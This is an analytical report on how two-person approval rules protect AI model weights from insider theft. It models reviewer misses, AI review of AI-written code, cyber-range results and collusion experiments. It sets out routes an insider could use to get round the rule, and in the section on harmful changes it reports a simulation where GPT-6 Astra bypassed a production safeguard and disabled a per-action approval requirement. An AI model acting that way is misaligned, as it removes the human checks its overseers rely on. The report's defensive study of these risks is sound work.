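A third reviewer cuts misses by a factor of ten if the reviewers' misses are independent. If a fifth of misses share a cause, a third reviewer barely helps, and even ten reviewers would miss 2 per cent of bad requests. Removing the shared cause is more effective. Halving the misses it produces would reduce the pair's misses from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent, while halving each reviewer's separate misses would reduce them only to 2.2 per cent.

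Reviewers can also fail together without relying on the same document, because some requests are harder to judge than others. For example, each reviewer might miss 5 per cent of easy bad requests and 55 per cent of hard ones. If nine in ten bad requests are easy, each reviewer misses 10 per cent overall, and both miss the same request about 3.3 per cent of the time. A thief would try to file the hard kind, which both reviewers would miss 30 per cent of the time. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes can therefore make a pair of reviewers look much safer than it is.

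### Review when AI writes the code

These calculations assume that reviewers have time to read what they approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when reviewers had less time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that programmers submit for review before adding it to the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

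Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Total volume was 3.1 times as high, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

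The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the pull request carefully.

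The percentages understate the change because the volume of pull requests tripled. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages start from the same period, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This is weak evidence about security, because developers usually reverse a change when it causes a visible problem, and a hidden route to the weights could exist without causing one.

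This was one company, with unlimited AI tools and unusual enthusiasm for them, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research and development projects, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that rising volume can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents.

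Access requests for weights are much rarer than pull requests, so a developer can protect its approvers from this pressure by giving them enough time. Code that can reach the weights is more exposed, because it may wait in the same review queue as all other code. The developer would have to identify that code and keep requiring human review of it, even when the queue is long.

### An AI as the second party

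An AI reviewer can check every request against the project records without the boredom a busy colleague might feel, or the embarrassment of refusing a friend. But there is little evidence of how often it catches a malicious request. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate the automated reviewers that are replacing people. The company's stable quality figures suggest that AI review did not let through a large number of ordinary defects, but the researchers did not plant security flaws to test whether it would find them.

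Anthropic has published no accuracy figure for the routine code reviews that Claude helps with. One changed line in a minor update that looks safe can send data to a different address. The company focuses on less sensitive files, which limits this risk only if it has classified the files correctly.

The effect of an AI reviewer depends on whether it joins or replaces the human approver. Suppose a human approver misses 10 per cent of bad requests and an AI reviewer misses 20 per cent, independently. If both must consent, together they miss 2 per cent. If the AI replaces the human, 20 per cent get through. The human may also relax because the AI has already checked the request, which resembles Sagan's shirking. If the human then misses half of the bad requests the AI lets through, the pair misses 10 per cent, the same as the human working alone.

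A second AI reviewer may miss the same bad requests as the first. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a request that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Models from different companies differ more, but their developers train them on much of the same public text, so they may still make some of the same mistakes. A developer can test for this by giving two models the same 100 planted bad requests. If each model misses ten and their errors are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, the second model adds very little, because it catches only two of the ten requests that the first missed.

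The same problem arises when one AI writes code and another reviews it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end and reviewed about 84 per cent, so at least 74 per cent must have had both an AI author and an AI reviewer. If the two were the same model, the reviewer may have accepted the author's mistakes for the same reason that the author made them.

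Two human approvers can lose their independence if both consult the same assistant. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of bad requests when working alone, and the assistant misses 5 per cent. Each approver accepts the assistant's verdict half of the time and judges the request personally the other half. Each approver's miss rate then falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent. But the assistant's errors can mislead both approvers on the same request, so the share of bad requests that both miss rises from 1 per cent to 1.75 per cent. The developer would see that each approver had become more accurate and might not notice that the rule had become weaker. At least one approver should record a decision before consulting the assistant.

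## One insider using AI to get around the rule

An engineer who wants to steal model weights can get around a two-person rule by obtaining approval dishonestly, for example by lying about why she needs access, or by reaching the weights through a route that requires no approval. More careful approvers make only the first method harder.

Four classes of weakness could help her:

- a path to the weights that needs no approval;
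- a request that misleads an honest approver;
- an approver whom she impersonates, or whose account she takes over;
- a harmful change hidden in code that a colleague approves.

Until recently, exploiting any of these took either a skill that few employees have or a great deal of patience. AI may now supply some of both. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that the models a developer uses internally give a malicious insider powerful tools and are also valuable targets for theft. Her employer may therefore be giving her the best tool for getting around the rule, possibly before customers can use it.

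### Paths that need no approval

Most unguarded paths begin as oversights. Someone leaves a copy of the weights on a test server, gives a program more access than it needs, or forgets to remove an exception after an emergency. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an insider who bypasses the company's guarded interface by using compromised credentials to download weights directly from a model registry, where the company stores versions of its models.

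Finding a combination of permissions that lets one person get around the rule used to require someone who understood permissions across many systems and had weeks to study them. Few employees have both the knowledge and the time, which has protected companies by accident. An AI agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) can read every setting its user is allowed to see and check how the settings combine.

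*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave an AI agent an ordinary researcher's access to a separate copy of its research platform, which had the same defences as the original but no real data. The agent tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. It found a path of five independent steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's data without any action by those people. Nobody at AISI had known about the path, and its engineers thought routine review would have been unlikely to reveal it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model use.

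Of the published evidence, AISI's exercise comes closest to an insider looking for a way to reach the weights, because the agent started where a real employee would and searched real infrastructure. But AISI does not mention a two-person rule among the platform's controls. AISI's own specialists also built the agent and chose its task, so the exercise doesn't show that an employee without security training could have done the same.

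The best defence is to find the paths around the rule and close them, or put them under the same approval rule. Monitoring can catch some attempts on the paths that remain. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* also recommends alerts for unusually large downloads from the registry and for surges in outgoing traffic soon afterwards. These alerts suit weights because their size is hard to hide, whichever route the insider uses.

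### Misleading requests

To deceive an approver, a requester needs a believable story, so she has to know which projects need the weights, what a normal request looks like and what the approver is likely to question. An engineer on the right team already knows all this, so AI adds little to what she could write herself. It would help someone from another team more, because they could use it to turn project documents into a fluent technical justification.

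AI also makes good writing weaker evidence that a request is legitimate. An approver may once have trusted a detailed, well-argued request partly because it took effort and knowledge to write. Now anyone can produce one in seconds, and honest colleagues will send them too. Nurses and programmers already miss many errors that nobody is trying to hide, so approvers probably have little attention left for judging a requester's tone.

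Approvers can still rely on facts the requester does not control, such as project records or her manager's account of the task. AI cannot make a false statement match these sources unless the requester can change them. AI also makes no difference if a thief's request is truthful, and only limits on what she can do after approval will stop her.

### Impersonated approvers

In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected fraud at first. The doubts went away after a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

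The fraudsters persuaded someone with legitimate authority at Arup to make the payment, so they did not need to break into the company's systems. Several colleagues seemed to vouch for the payment, but the fraudsters were impersonating all of them, so their agreement added no independent confirmation. Impersonating one familiar person in live conversation used to take a gifted mimic, and impersonating a whole meeting was hardly possible. An insider would also know who approves requests and how those people talk.

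Faking an approver's face won't get past a system that accepts approval only from the approver's own account and physical security key. But a convincing caller might persuade the real approver to consent to an "urgent" request, or a help desk to issue a replacement key. Staff should therefore call back on a number they already have, and replacing a key should need a second person's approval, as access to the weights does.

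Attackers can also take over an approver's account without imitating anyone. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including the misuse of valid accounts and phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access. AI makes such messages easier to write well.

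A developer can make its approvers easier to protect by having fewer of them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of controls for RAND's most demanding security level, requires at least one designated custodian to take part in any dual authorization for operations on model weights. A developer can give a few custodians better-protected devices and more training than it could give 200 ordinary colleagues. The custodians need that protection because an insider would know exactly whom to target.

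### Harmful changes in approved code

An engineer who cannot get access to the weights herself may be able to change a program that has it. A colleague has to approve the change, so to avoid the access rule she must get the change past a code reviewer. She has to write something useful that also opens a route to the weights, and make the harmful part look like ordinary work. Few programmers know both the code and their reviewers well enough to do this.

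AI reduces the programming skill an insider needs. It also gives reviewers more code to read, which makes them more likely to approve a change without inspecting it closely. Where AI writes most of the code, a dangerous line looks like the AI's mistake. If a colleague finds it, the insider can blame her coding assistant, which would be harder if she had written the line herself.

Some evidence suggests that models can make changes of this kind, though it concerns models misbehaving on their own. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. In another, it turned off a requirement for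 approval of each action. An honest engineer could therefore submit a change written by a model without realising that it weakens the two-person rule.

The simulation did not test whether a human reviewer would have noticed these changes, or how often a model could hide one on request. Braz and colleagues' experiments with planted flaws suggest that many reviewers would miss them, but those flaws looked like honest errors. The best defence is to send any code that can reach the weights or change the approval system to security specialists instead of the general review queue.

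### What the cyber evaluations measured

Most evidence about AI's ability to find unguarded paths comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

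By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the first range in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that this version completed a second range, modelled on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six on the first range could be due to chance, because a model with a constant success rate of 45 per cent would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about equally often. The second range is better evidence of progress, because the earlier version had failed to complete it.

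Both networks were small and undefended. The model started with access to them and was not penalized for setting off alarms. Its starting access makes the result less informative about outsiders, who must first break in, but an insider also starts with access. The lack of a penalty matters more for an insider, because any alert would point to an account in her name.

AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. The network imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, management and research. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and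 GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This is an important result for multi-party authorization, because anyone who controls the machines that run an approval system may be able to switch the requirement off. But there are several reasons not to read it as a forecast of what an insider could do to a real developer:

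- AISI disabled the models' safeguards, which would normally lead them to refuse many requests of this kind.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials.
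- The models only had to gain control. They did not have to copy terabytes of data out of the network unnoticed.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI plans to run separate tests that start inside and outside the network, and the ones that start inside should be more informative about insiders.

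Models have been less successful in tests on real products. The security company Irregular gave them real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, and on hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

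Some sceptics think the alarm about these models is exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks without causing comparable concern at its launch. AISI ran its own tests, which partly answers the charge that Anthropic was praising its own product, but not the objection that success on a cyber range may not carry over to a defended company.

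The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. At an AI developer, the weaknesses most likely to be exploited may therefore be the ones that staff already know about but have not had time to fix.

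Safeguards also hinder an insider less than these tests might suggest. She may have legitimate access to an internal model with fewer restrictions, though her employer can record everything she asks it. Or she can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on her own computer, where no provider can refuse or monitor her requests. In 2025, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. A later comparison found smaller gaps, but AISI cautions that the smaller gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

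### AI as a person's assistant

The AI worked alone in all of these ranges. An insider would tell it what she knows about the company and steer it away from actions that attract attention. AISI did not measure how much the models in the December test could help a human attacker, but it expects that human direction could improve the results.

The exercise on AISI's own platform is closer to this arrangement. In one part, a security researcher directed a model, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand. This also uncovered the five-step path. But AISI did not ask a similar researcher to search without AI, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the model.

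*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has a better design. It compares novices using AI with novices working without it, human experts, and models working alone. A cybersecurity trial with the same design could show whether AI turns an ordinary employee into a capable attacker or mainly saves time for people who already have the skill. A developer would then know whether to worry about a handful of security engineers or the entire staff.

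No published trial appears to have tested an insider against a two-person rule, with or without AI. Such a trial would need volunteers with ordinary employee accounts, dummy weights behind an approval system, and approvers who have other work to do and don't know which requests are part of the test. The researchers would give AI to half the volunteers and record whether each avoided the rule, defeated it or got caught. Until someone runs such a trial, any estimate of how much AI weakens the rule has to combine evidence about software with evidence about human reviewers, collected in different settings.

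### A model of unguarded paths

A modest improvement in searching could greatly increase an insider's chance of finding a way around the rule. Suppose a developer's systems contain 20 unguarded paths to the weights, and an insider has the same probability, p, of finding each one, independently of the others. She misses all 20 with probability (1 − p)^20, so she finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^20.

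| Chance of finding each path | 20 paths open | 5 paths open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 5% |
| 10% | 88% | 41% |

Without AI, she might have a 1 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 paths, which gives her an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. If AI raises her chance for each path to 10 per cent, her overall chance rises to 88 per cent. If the developer closes 15 of the paths before she starts, her overall chance with AI falls to 41 per cent. Closing three-quarters of the paths removes only about half of the risk because she needs just one. The developer would have to close 18 paths to bring her chance back to roughly 18 per cent.

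A tenfold rise in the chance of finding a path is plausible when the path is long. If a path has five steps and the insider works out each of them 40 per cent of the time, she completes the path about 1 per cent of the time. If AI raises her success at each step to 63 per cent, she completes it about 10 per cent of the time. Getting better at searching in general therefore helps her most with obscure, complicated paths, which are also the ones human reviewers are most likely to have overlooked.

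The assumption that the paths are independent is doubtful, because several may come from one mistake, such as a faulty template that engineers used to set permissions on every server. In the extreme case, all 20 paths share one cause, which the insider either recognises or doesn't. Her chance of finding at least one path is then 10 per cent rather than 88 per cent, and the developer can close them all by correcting the template.

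Uncertainty about the AI itself has a similar effect. If the model is equally likely to be good at this company's systems, with a 19 per cent chance of finding each path, or bad at them, with a 1 per cent chance, the average is still 10 per cent. But a good model would find at least one path 98.5 per cent of the time and a bad one 18 per cent, so the overall chance is about 58 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is therefore too high if success on one path makes success on the others more likely, as it probably does.

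The model also leaves out the risk of getting caught. If she has to try 20 suspected paths, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of causing an alert that someone follows up, she has a 64 per cent chance of exposure before she finishes. An outsider whose attempt fails can disappear and try again from another account, but an employee may lose her job or go to prison, so even mediocre monitoring could deter her from using what AI finds.

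### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

An insider already has a working account, knows which teams cut corners, and can choose when to act, and AI adds to these advantages. She needs only one way around the rule, while the defenders have to guard against all of them. If the weights were safe mainly because no one on the staff was both skilled and dishonest, an AI tool that supplies the skill leaves them protected mainly by the staff's honesty.

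But defenders can search the same systems before she does. They can use the complete source code and every permission setting, try out attacks on a copy of the system, and ignore any alarms they set off. AISI's engineers found and fixed the five-step path in this way. If defenders use the same model as the insider, they will also tend to find the paths she would have found. In the example above, the five remaining paths might then be so hard to find that she has only a 1 per cent chance of finding each, which would reduce her chance of finding at least one from 41 per cent to about 5 per cent.

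This advantage depends on timing. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the best model at the end of a year could handle tasks almost six times as long as the best model at the start. A developer that searches its systems once a year could therefore be defending against a much weaker tool than its staff are using. It is unusually well placed to avoid this because its security team can use each new model before anyone else does.

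Finding a weakness is also easier than fixing it. Having models read its source code gave AISI more serious-looking reports than any other method, but many were exaggerated, described deliberate choices or concerned problems that another control already dealt with. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time even though it had seemed the most efficient. Fuller access to a system can therefore slow defenders down unless they also test which weaknesses someone could exploit.

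A competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain after defenders search for them. The finalists built automated systems to search software that contained 70 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that in the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, which left 27 (39 per cent) open. Newer systems would probably do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that defenders who search first will find and close every flaw.

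It is also unclear how much AI helps people repair flaws. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) describe a planned experiment in which people patch software both with and without AI. They hypothesize that AI makes the work faster but leads to more superficial repairs, which pass ordinary tests but leave the program insecure. If they are right, a developer could believe they had closed a path around the two-person rule when a patient insider could still find a way through it.

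The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets a developer enforce dual authorization through either split knowledge of a key or approval software. Split knowledge protects better against an insider with a capable model, because approval software may contain a flaw that the model can find. One share of a properly split key reveals nothing about the rest, so even a better model cannot work out the missing share. The insider has to steal the second share from its holder, or wait until a server has decrypted the weights for use and look for an unguarded path there.

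## Two insiders acting together, with and without AI

An insider who cannot find a way around a two-person rule can look for a colleague to help her satisfy it. If any two authorised people can release the weights together, the rule does not stop two who both want to steal them, and the system records the theft as a properly authorised transfer. Splitting a key between them doesn't help, because they can combine their shares. The rule still makes theft harder, because the thief needs a partner and can't recruit one without telling somebody her plan.

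### Three robberies

Pedersen describes three robberies in which the thieves had to get past two keys or two keyholders. The robberies involved very different mixtures of willing help, carelessness and force.

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company was carrying gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris, in safes with two different locks. It kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open the safes on the way. Edward Ager, a career criminal, cultivated contacts inside the company. One of them, William Tester, gave him a wax impression of one key in London. Ager took an impression of the other in the port of Folkestone, where a careless railway employee kept it in an unlocked cupboard. He therefore needed only one corrupt insider to copy both keys. When officials in Boulogne weighed the boxes, one was about 40 pounds lighter than the London records showed and the other two were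 slightly heavier. The police caught nobody until Ager confessed 16 months later to take revenge on a co-conspirator.

In November 1983 six armed men entered a warehouse near Heathrow Airport owned by the security company Brink's-Mat. Two guards held keys to the vault, and each knew part of the combination. Another employee had willingly given the gang a key to the front door, details of the alarm system and the identities of the two guards. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over the guards to make them open the vault, and left with three tons of gold. Split knowledge had prevented the corrupt employee from opening the vault himself, but it also meant that the gang knew whom to threaten once he had identified the guards.

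The gang that robbed the Northern Bank in 2004 controlled both keyholders by threatening their families, so it did not need a willing insider. Prosecutors later charged one of the two, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and claimed that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008 (Bunn and Sagan, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, 2014). Even after a long investigation, it can be hard to tell a coerced keyholder from a willing one.

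Willing conspirators may quarrel, lose their nerve or confess, as Ager did, but a coerced keyholder has a strong reason to keep quiet until the theft is over. A developer that considers only the chance that two employees want to steal the weights will underestimate the chance that two employees help steal them, since one or both could be coerced.

### How often insiders conspire

Bunn and Sagan, who had disagreed about whether extra guards make a site safer, jointly warned managers never to assume that insider conspiracies are impossible. Many nuclear sites design their security to stop only one insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders acting together, and only a few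 considered such a group even somewhat credible.

Insiders do sometimes conspire. In one database of crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 per cent involved insider conspiracies. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. In October 1984 two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, one of them a long-serving guard and her personal favourite, conspired to kill her and succeeded. Both were Sikhs, and she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists that June. Other officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because she thought it would undermine her claim to be secular.

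Bunn and Sagan also count the Northern Bank robbery as an insider conspiracy, although both keyholders acted under threat. Their category therefore includes coerced insiders as well as willing ones, and the 10 per cent figure may also include both.

Fraud investigators find collusion far more often. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. One person acted alone in 51 per cent of the cases, two acted together in 18 per cent, and three or more in 31 per cent. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone offender, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. The report suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they are better at getting past controls.

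These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner chose to submit, so they do not show how many employees would agree to join one. That weakens their apparent conflict with the usual justification for a two-person rule, that malicious collusion is much rarer than one person misbehaving alone. Other employees made up 48 per cent of the partners, vendors 29 per cent and customers 11 per cent, so perhaps a quarter of all the cases involved a second employee. Where a company already requires two signatures, a dishonest employee has to find a partner or give up, so a high share of collusion among the remaining frauds could mean that controls have stopped many of the people who would have acted alone.

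Even with those qualifications, ACFE's data suggest that collusion is more than a remote possibility. Criminal record checks would have caught few of the offenders, since 88 per cent had no known history of fraud charges or convictions. Seniority doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 750 fraudsters by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 62 per cent had colluded. Those who colluded tended to be more senior and to have worked at the company longer than those who acted alone. An AI developer would probably also choose senior, long-serving staff to approve access to weights.

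### Counting dishonest pairs

Suppose 200 people at a developer may request or approve access to the weights. They form 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 possible pairs. If each person independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, as in the earlier illustration, the expected number of willing pairs is 0.02. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected number is about 2, a hundred times as many.

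The number of people matters in much the same way. The first three rows of this table use RAND's suggested SL3 limits on access.

| People with access | Possible pairs | Expected willing pairs if 0.1% are willing | Expected willing pairs if 1% are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

With 200 people and a 1 per cent chance that each is willing, the expected number of willing pairs is 2, but the probability that the company employs at least two willing people is about 60 per cent. The average is this high because a few more willing people add many pairs. Four willing people, for example, would make six pairs.

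The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because colleagues often have the same grievance at the same time. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 per cent of cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a transfer. A round of redundancies can put dozens of people through such an experience in the same week.

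Suppose that in 19 years out of 20 each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of being willing, but in the twentieth a bitter dispute raises everyone's chance to 2 per cent. Each person's chance averages about 0.2 per cent over the 20 years. If each person's willingness were independent of everyone else's, that average would give 0.08 expected willing pairs a year. Because the dispute affects everyone at once, the expected number averages 0.42, more than five times as many. Nearly all of the risk comes from the year of the dispute, so a developer that estimates its risk from an ordinary year would miss most of it.

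### Finding a partner

Two people willing to collude can work in the same building for years without discovering each other. One of them has to propose it first, and that person takes most of the risk.

Suppose that each colleague the engineer approaches agrees 5 per cent of the time, reports her 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise refuses silently. After a silent refusal she can try somebody else, so only an agreement or a report ends the search. Agreements make up 5 out of every 35 of those outcomes, so she has a 14 per cent chance of finding a partner before anyone reports her. The search takes about three approaches on average. When it succeeds, about two colleagues on average will have refused without reporting her, and either could still report her later.

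Her chances depend heavily on how many people would report her. She would succeed a third of the time if 10 per cent of colleagues would report her, and 71 per cent of the time if 2 per cent would. Few organisations know their own figure. Bunn and Sagan conclude that employees systematically underreport signs of trouble. One of their examples is Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants before his arrest in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. In the sabotage study, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour by 97 per cent of the insiders before the sabotage, but the organisations had ignored it.

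Fraud cases are somewhat more encouraging. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's report, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees. But a typical fraud had been going on for 12 months when it was discovered. Some stolen money may still be recoverable after that long, but an insider could copy the weights in an afternoon.

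The calculation also treats every colleague as equally likely to agree. A real insider would start with the friend she trusts most, and could first test him by complaining about the company without revealing her plan. If she can pick colleagues who each have a 20 per cent chance of agreeing and a 10 per cent chance of reporting her, she succeeds in two searches out of three.

An insider looking for an accomplice might naturally turn to an approver who rarely asks questions. In an experiment by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023), participants reported their own performance on a task and could cheat for money, while a leader could choose whether to check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and felt closer to them. A second study found this benefit when the two cheated together, but not when the participant cheated at the leader's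 expense. An approver who overlooks small irregularities may therefore become popular, and may already have a good deal to hide by the time someone asks him to overlook a large one.

After recruiting a partner, the requester still has to get her request to him. If she can choose the approver, she will choose him, but if the system assigns one of the other 199 people at random, the chance that it picks him is 1 in 199. The other 198 might approve the request anyway if it looks routine, so a partner matters most for requests that an honest colleague would refuse.

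### Experiments with a second decision-maker

The calculations leave out what happens when one member of a pair has doubts. Economists call the two-person rule the "four-eyes principle", and several have run laboratory experiments to test whether a second person makes corruption less likely.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 participants at the University of Munich for a bribery game. In each of ten rounds, one player, the briber, could send another, the official, up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the bribe then decided whether to return the favour. Doing so cost the official 4 units and gave the briber 16, but it took 24 units away from other participants or from a donation to a medical charity. In some groups one official decided alone. In others two officials decided jointly, and either could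 veto returning the favour. If they disagreed, they voted again, then exchanged messages for one minute and voted a last time. If they still disagreed, they did not return the favour.

Adding a second official made corruption more common, even though one honest official was enough to block a deal. Deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one official and 47 per cent of the time with two who each received the full bribe. When the two had to share the bribe, the figure was still 42 per cent.

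The officials' votes and messages help to explain why. When two officials disagreed at first, the one who could have blocked the deal gave way in most cases. They ended up making the corrupt choice 73 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe, and 53 per cent of the time when they shared it. Schikora sorted the messages into 132 statements and found that 56 per cent argued for a strategy for getting more money from the briber, while only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. He concludes that groups are better than individuals at working out how to profit from a corrupt relationship, and that the member with the most profitable idea tends to win the argument.

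This is a serious warning about veto power, but the game left out the main protection for weights against collusion, the risk of revealing a dishonest plan to an unsuspecting colleague who might report it. The briber made the same offer to both officials, neither could report the other, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. Participants earned about €14 on average. The closest parallel at an AI company is two colleagues who have both heard the proposal, for example because an outsider offered each of them money. Schikora's results suggest that if they discuss it, the reluctant one may become willing.

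Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had more encouraging results in *Do two bribe less than one?*, which applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering the bribe instead of the officials receiving it. The principle made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Participants also faced a 0.3 per cent chance of being caught and excluded from the experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but together they rule out the claim that pairs are always more corrupt, or always less corrupt, than individuals. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples to show that popular anti-corruption measures can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

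A second person seems to help more when that person's job is to expose corruption. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a "monitor" who might report it was present, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. By contrast, Schikora's second official shared in the proceeds and could only block a deal. An approver at an AI company is somewhere between the two. He can report a colleague, but he usually works alongside her, and anyone who bribes her can bribe him too.

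### Trust between cheats

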